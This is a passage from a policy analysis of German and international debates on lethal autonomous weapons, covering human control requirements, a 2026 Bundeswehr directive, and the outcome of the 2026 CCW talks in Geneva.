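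Sauer also warns that enemies could cheaply fool expensive weapons. His examples, from 2022, are self-driving cars that ran stop signs altered with a little reflective tape, and image recognition that mistook turtles for rifles and school buses for snowploughs. These examples are too old to show how easily someone could deceive a weapon built in 2026. The ministry still treats the problem as open. Its directive requires qualified staff who did not develop a system to check how well it copes with altered inputs before it is used. According to Grübel and Müller, the Bundeswehr has also experimented with ways to disrupt the image recognition in enemy drones so that the drones could no longer detect and follow people.

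### Deciding inside an engagement box

In their 2026 paper, Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues want to delegate much more. They propose to automate the last two steps of a common military model of decision-making, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Weapons would in principle operate and decide by themselves inside an engagement box, a zone fixed in advance, but a human decision-maker could step in. They also want AI to let one operator handle many drones.

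They give three reasons. Weapons that do not wait for an order react much faster. They are also harder to jam, because a drone that decides on board needs no constant radio link to a pilot. And they are cheap compared with what an enemy may have to spend to shoot them down. The authors hope swarms used against enemy drones could temporarily win control of the air over a small area. Tanks and infantry could then cross the "death zone" near the front, though the authors note that this would take a large supply of drones.

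As safeguards, they want the weapons' AI functions to be auditable and their use to follow the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. Their proposed human-in-command standard, with its override and audit trails, would apply here too. They also ask for facilities to test how machines interact with people and with other machines. Tests between machines could reveal some of the chain reactions that Sauer fears, but not those involving an enemy's system, which would not be available for testing.

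Human intervention is the proposal's weak point. The paper allows it but does not require it, and the proposal's main advantages make it harder. If an enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer stop a weapon that continues on its own, and the paper does not specify whether the weapon should then carry on, wait or break off. An operator with twenty drones also has less attention for each than an operator with one.

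German citizens seem to want military AI that protects soldiers and stays under human control. *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal 2026) evaluates an online survey from the second half of 2025, in which 76% agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should come before doubts about autonomous systems, and 87% wanted people to keep control of military AI. Asked about autonomous weapons such as drones, 41% were against and 27% in favour. When the question mentioned lethal decisions, opposition rose and support fell by about ten percentage points each. Masuhr and Schaal also point out that respondents may understand "human control" in different ways.

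### The frigate and the city

Sauer uses two cases to show that human control takes different forms. In one, a frigate on the high seas automatically defends itself against hypersonic cruise missiles. He writes that a person can control this effectively without constantly intervening in each decision. In the other, infantry in a city use a loitering munition against enemy forces. He thinks a person must choose and engage the target in this case, for ethical and legal reasons. The Bundeswehr has decided to buy such munitions, so the second case is now a practical one.

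Neither Sauer nor the 2026 authors test the engagement box against these cases. The comparison that follows is an inference from the two texts.

For the frigate, the box would be the airspace around the ship. The system attacks objects, few civilians are likely to be nearby, and an incoming missile moves unlike almost anything else. The commander who switches the system on can foresee what it will do and remains answerable for it. This would meet Sauer's standard, provided the crew know which other aircraft are in the zone and can switch the system off. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, which shows that crews do not always know which aircraft are there.

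In a city, the same box would not be enough. It limits where the munition can strike, but residents, medics or soldiers trying to surrender may enter after launch, so the person who drew it cannot foresee the effects. To intervene, that person would have to notice the mistake within seconds and still have a working link to the munition. Sauer would reject a munition that searched for human features, however small the box was. He could accept a box that only confined the munition while a soldier chose each target, though the weapon would then no longer be deciding for itself.

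Many likely uses fall between these two cases. A munition might attack only tanks, for twenty minutes, over open ground that scouts have just observed. Sauer's rules could allow this, because the target profile is military and a commander could foresee the result fairly well. Whether they do would depend on how recent the scouts' information was and how reliably the munition could distinguish tanks from tractors, which geographic limits can't guarantee.

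Grübel and Müller accept loitering munitions more readily than Sauer does. Their example is the American Switchblade, for which a person sets the area and the target beforehand, then follows the attack on a screen and can intervene. They take this as a sign of sufficient human control, though they acknowledge that the drone identifies the target and attacks by itself. The weapon comes close to what Sauer demands in a city if the soldier has picked out a particular vehicle, but not if the soldier has entered only a type of vehicle for the drone to find.

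Grübel and Müller also recognise that a button for intervening is useless if a soldier does not dare to press it. A soldier may believe that the machine is wrong but also know that people make mistakes. Grübel and Müller want training in Innere Führung to prepare soldiers for this dilemma.

### The defence ministry's directive

Directive K-9000/102 has been in force since 9 April 2026, a few weeks after the KAS paper came out. It applies to the defence ministry (BMVg) and everything under it, including the Bundeswehr. The public version follows a classified one in most respects. The directive distinguishes human control from human interaction. People are to take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. Less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in urban areas. Sauer draws almost exactly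 the same contrast with his examples of the frigate and the infantry.

The ministry adopts the position that Germany and France share, which speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For weapons with autonomous AI functions, this means among other things that people:

- have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it;
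- test and certify the weapon, and can monitor its reliability;
- set the rules for its use and a precise frame for each mission, with its objective, types of target, duration and area;
- carry out the legal review of new weapons that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires;
- bear responsibility for using the weapon, including for breaches of humanitarian law, and use it only within a responsible chain of command.

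The directive requires the ministry to ensure such judgement and control in its own weapons with autonomous functions. An engagement box sets only the area, which is one of the four limits on a mission. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues may expect the rules of engagement to set the other three, but they do not say so. Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry describes AI as a tool that supports decisions, not as an autonomous decision-maker. That description is hard to reconcile with weapons that decide for themselves inside a box, or with the ministry's own view that some attacks need no human interaction.

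The directive supplies much of the guideline that Sauer found missing. Germany now has an official, current text that requires human control and adapts it to the setting. But the directive covers AI, whereas Sauer wanted a guideline on autonomy, which weapons can have without any recent AI.

The larger difference concerns which weapons Germany renounces. The directive's section on human control does not exclude weapons that recognise people by their body heat or gait. The ministry's definition of LAWS covers weapons only if they are meant primarily to use lethal force against people alone, act without any human influence or control, and learn from what they do. A munition that targeted people by their body heat, in an area and for a time set by an officer, would probably fall outside this definition, but Sauer would have the Bundeswehr give it up.

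## What do KAS authors expect from arms control at the United Nations?

KAS authors expect little from arms control at the United Nations in the near future. Sauer, who has dealt with the subject most, thinks a treaty on autonomy in weapons is possible and necessary, but by 2023 he no longer wanted Germany to wait for one.

### The security dilemma

Sauer argued for arms control in *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, an interview with KAS's foreign policy journal International Reports. It probably dates from 2019 or 2020, because it calls Ursula von der Leyen a former defence minister and treats the "Trump-Putin-Xi-era" as the present. He worried less about robot uprisings than about armed forces rushing to use technology that was still rather "dumb". For example, he said that a gun turret from the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov, using the image recognition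 of the time, would probably struggle to tell soldiers from civilians and would almost certainly not notice a soldier surrendering.

Governments may build such weapons even if they would prefer a world without them, because none can be sure that its rivals will hold back. Each government that builds them as a precaution gives its rivals more reason to do the same, which political scientists call a security dilemma. Sauer cited Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States did not want to be the first to cross the Rubicon but had to be prepared to be the second. If every country prepares to be second, all of them develop the weapons, and a false report that one has started using them could lead the others to use theirs.

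Sauer considered the dangers all states share, above all escalation at machine speed, far greater than the risk that a single state falls behind. He believed the leading powers understood this. The Chinese had even coined the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the fighting.

Because of this shared awareness, Sauer thought arms control was possible in principle. The superpowers limited their nuclear weapons despite their rivalry, and other agreements cover chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. He added that the most advanced countries would gain most from rules. Autonomy in weapons relies largely on civilian technology, which spreads quickly, so no country could monopolise it as the United States for a while monopolised stealth aircraft. But rules would require a leading power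 to give up an advantage now to avoid a danger later, and it may expect to stay ahead. American and Russian opposition to binding rules in 2026 suggests that Sauer's argument has not persuaded the governments it was meant for.

He also doubted that China would sign a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, although it had said at the UN that it was willing to. He called such offers a "diplomatic smokescreen". In 2022, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, Vanessa Vohs and Paula Köhler of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin institute that advises the government and parliament, gave a more specific reason for doubt. They pointed out that China would count a weapon as autonomous only if it could change or expand its own mission. A ban using that definition would exclude nearly everything that armed forces now use or are likely to buy.

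Germany's own proposal has a similar gap. In 2021 France and Germany suggested banning "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which they too defined partly by the ability to modify their mission. Unlike China's definition, their proposal also covers weapons that select and attack targets within a framework set by people. They wanted to regulate these weapons, so the value of the proposal depends mostly on how strict the regulation would be.

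### Why compliance is hard to check

In the interview, Sauer said that arms control should regulate what soldiers do with technology, not the technology itself. Most of the progress happens in civilian industry, where people want its benefits and probably could not stop it anyway. He wanted more human involvement in a planned attack than in intercepting a projectile, and later made a similar distinction with his examples of the infantry and the frigate.

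Such rules are hard to verify. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads and their missiles, but they cannot check for human control that way. Taking apart a loitering munition might show that it can attack by itself, but not whether a soldier chose its last target. After an inspection, a software update could also change what the munition does.

Sauer said he did not know whether or how states could solve this problem. Research on monitoring the use of weapons, rather than their number, was still at an early stage, and he thought it too soon for a final verdict. He did not think the difficulty justified having no rules. States sometimes break arms control agreements, he said, but only an agreed rule gives others a legitimate basis for sanctions.

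The audit trails that the 2026 paper calls for in the Bundeswehr could help here, though the paper does not propose them for this purpose. Records of who approved an attack would help investigators after a suspected violation. But a government would have to show secret military data to outsiders, who would need a way to check that nobody had altered it. Records of past attacks would also do little to reassure a rival who fears future attacks with the same weapon, and that fear drives the security dilemma.

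### Germany first, Geneva afterwards

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the CCW talks. Delegates from any member state can attend, and the group decides by consensus, so one country can block a result. In March 2022 Russia used a session to justify its invasion of Ukraine. Many delegates left the room during its closing remarks.

In the anthology, Sauer called it pointless to wait any longer for the UN to set a direction. Even before the invasion, he wrote, nobody could have expected consensus in Geneva. He therefore wanted Germany to regulate its own weapons first and then campaign for an international agreement, reversing the usual order. The SWP researchers had recommended much the same a year earlier. They attributed the lack of a German position partly to differences between the foreign office and the defence ministry, and partly to Germany's habit of seeking agreement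 with important partners before it acts. They were not entirely detached, because the foreign office helped to fund their project.

A national rule makes Germany more credible because its diplomats worked with France for years towards prohibitions and obligations for everyone, while the Bundeswehr had no comparable rule of its own. Sauer also expected a clear position to help the government talk to citizens' groups that worry about these weapons. German officials can check whether the Bundeswehr follows a German rule much more easily than they could inspect a foreign army, although other governments would still have to trust what Germany tells them.

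But a state can have national rules and still oppose binding international ones, as the United States has long done. A government can also cite its own directive as proof that it needs no treaty. Sauer's second step therefore does not follow automatically from his first, and German diplomats would have to keep pressing for it.

The gain for military cooperation is more certain. Besides the Future Combat Air System, Sauer mentions the Main Ground Combat System, a planned Franco-German successor to today's battle tanks. With a published German rule, the partners in such projects know what the Bundeswehr will accept. But if the rule is much stricter than theirs, it may create the friction that Sauer wants to avoid.

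Allies can disagree even about wording. The SWP researchers reported that the United States rejected the term "human control", because it understood this as direct manual intervention in a weapon, and preferred "human judgment". They advised Germany to use both terms, as the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun to do. The defence ministry's directive of April 2026 uses both.

A national rule does not bind states that refuse to adopt one. Sauer replied that this would hardly matter militarily, but his reply does not address the shared dangers he described in the interview. If two automated systems react to each other, German restraint slows only one of them. It also does not protect civilians attacked with another country's weapons. A national rule can be worth having for Germany's own sake, but it cannot replace the treaty.

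The 2026 paper is the nearest thing to an official KAS line on military AI, but it contains no proposal for arms control, the step Sauer wanted national rules to prepare for. Its subject is what the Bundeswehr lacks, so the omission does not show that its authors oppose a treaty. But they argue that only AI can repel attacks that use AI, which is how a government caught in the security dilemma reasons, and they do not discuss how to get out of it.

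### What the talks produced in 2026

The expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could discuss what rules should contain without first deciding whether the rules would be binding. The Dutch ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government briefing for UN delegates.

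Delegates worked mostly on a draft that the chair kept revising. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), they were still arguing in September 2025 about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. By December they had provisionally agreed on a description of LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This description is close to Sauer's approach, which looks at who or what performs these functions, and is much broader than China's definition.

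The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 countries the next day. Sauer and the SWP researchers had led readers to expect less. The SWP researchers had thought the group would very likely be declared a failure after its July 2022 session.

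Agreement required concessions. In *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rohrbach (2026) describes how American and Russian delegates attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years. The final text lost a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. Negotiators also weakened or removed passages on how existing law applies, such as when a weapon needs a new legal review after a software update. Rohrbach judges the text as a supporter of a ban, but the change on legal reviews also matters to people who oppose or doubt a ban, because an update can alter how autonomous a weapon is.

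Some governments gave their own interpretation of what remained. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that the group's work must not become a step towards a binding instrument.

The CCW states then met in Geneva for their seventh review conference, which began on 16 November. Shortly before, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service, had called a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but their proposal failed. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

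Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, states that around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The organisers also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

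Switzerland, which chaired the conference, presented the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and called it a significant step. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes that statement alongside a Swiss news report in which campaigners call the result the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because delegates may now draft a whole instrument and not just elements of one, but any state can still block it or prevent it from becoming binding.

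Germany's position has become clearer since Sauer wrote. It now has a defence ministry directive, and Rohrbach writes that it has supported the aim of binding regulation since the debate began. But it was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and it has not adopted all of Sauer's programme. The Bundestag's researchers, citing the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, describe a two-tier approach that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all others. Sauer's national rule would have brought Germany close to this approach, but the directive does not exclude weapons that target people.

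The conference met only seven months after the directive took effect, too soon to judge whether a national rule gives Germany more influence. The American and Russian governments objected to new international law as such, and a German directive was unlikely to change that.

### Going ahead without every state

States that want rules could also bypass the consensus procedure by turning to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. A few opponents cannot block its resolutions, but the resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it passed resolution 79/62, which called for consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. In 2022 the SWP researchers had thought a General Assembly resolution could carry political weight, but only with broad support. They also suggested coordinating positions within NATO and the EU, though they accepted that regional bodies could not settle the matter.

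The SPD-aligned Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung has published a bolder proposal. In *Code and conflict*, Minor (2025) argues that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians better even if some states stayed out. She thinks a broad group of countries could now negotiate a treaty, and wants governments from different regions, including some with a military interest in these weapons, to prepare it together. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. In November it counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

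Sauer's own examples of successful arms control support Minor's case. States negotiated the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China, and Germany joined both. Sauer also claims that Germany loses little militarily by binding itself while others refuse. If so, it should also lose little by joining a treaty that they reject.

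However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put its members under the same pressure to leave, particularly if they came to believe that human control was making them lose battles. Such a treaty would be most likely to last if it banned only weapons that its members could do without in a war, which is also how Sauer chose what the Bundeswehr should give up.
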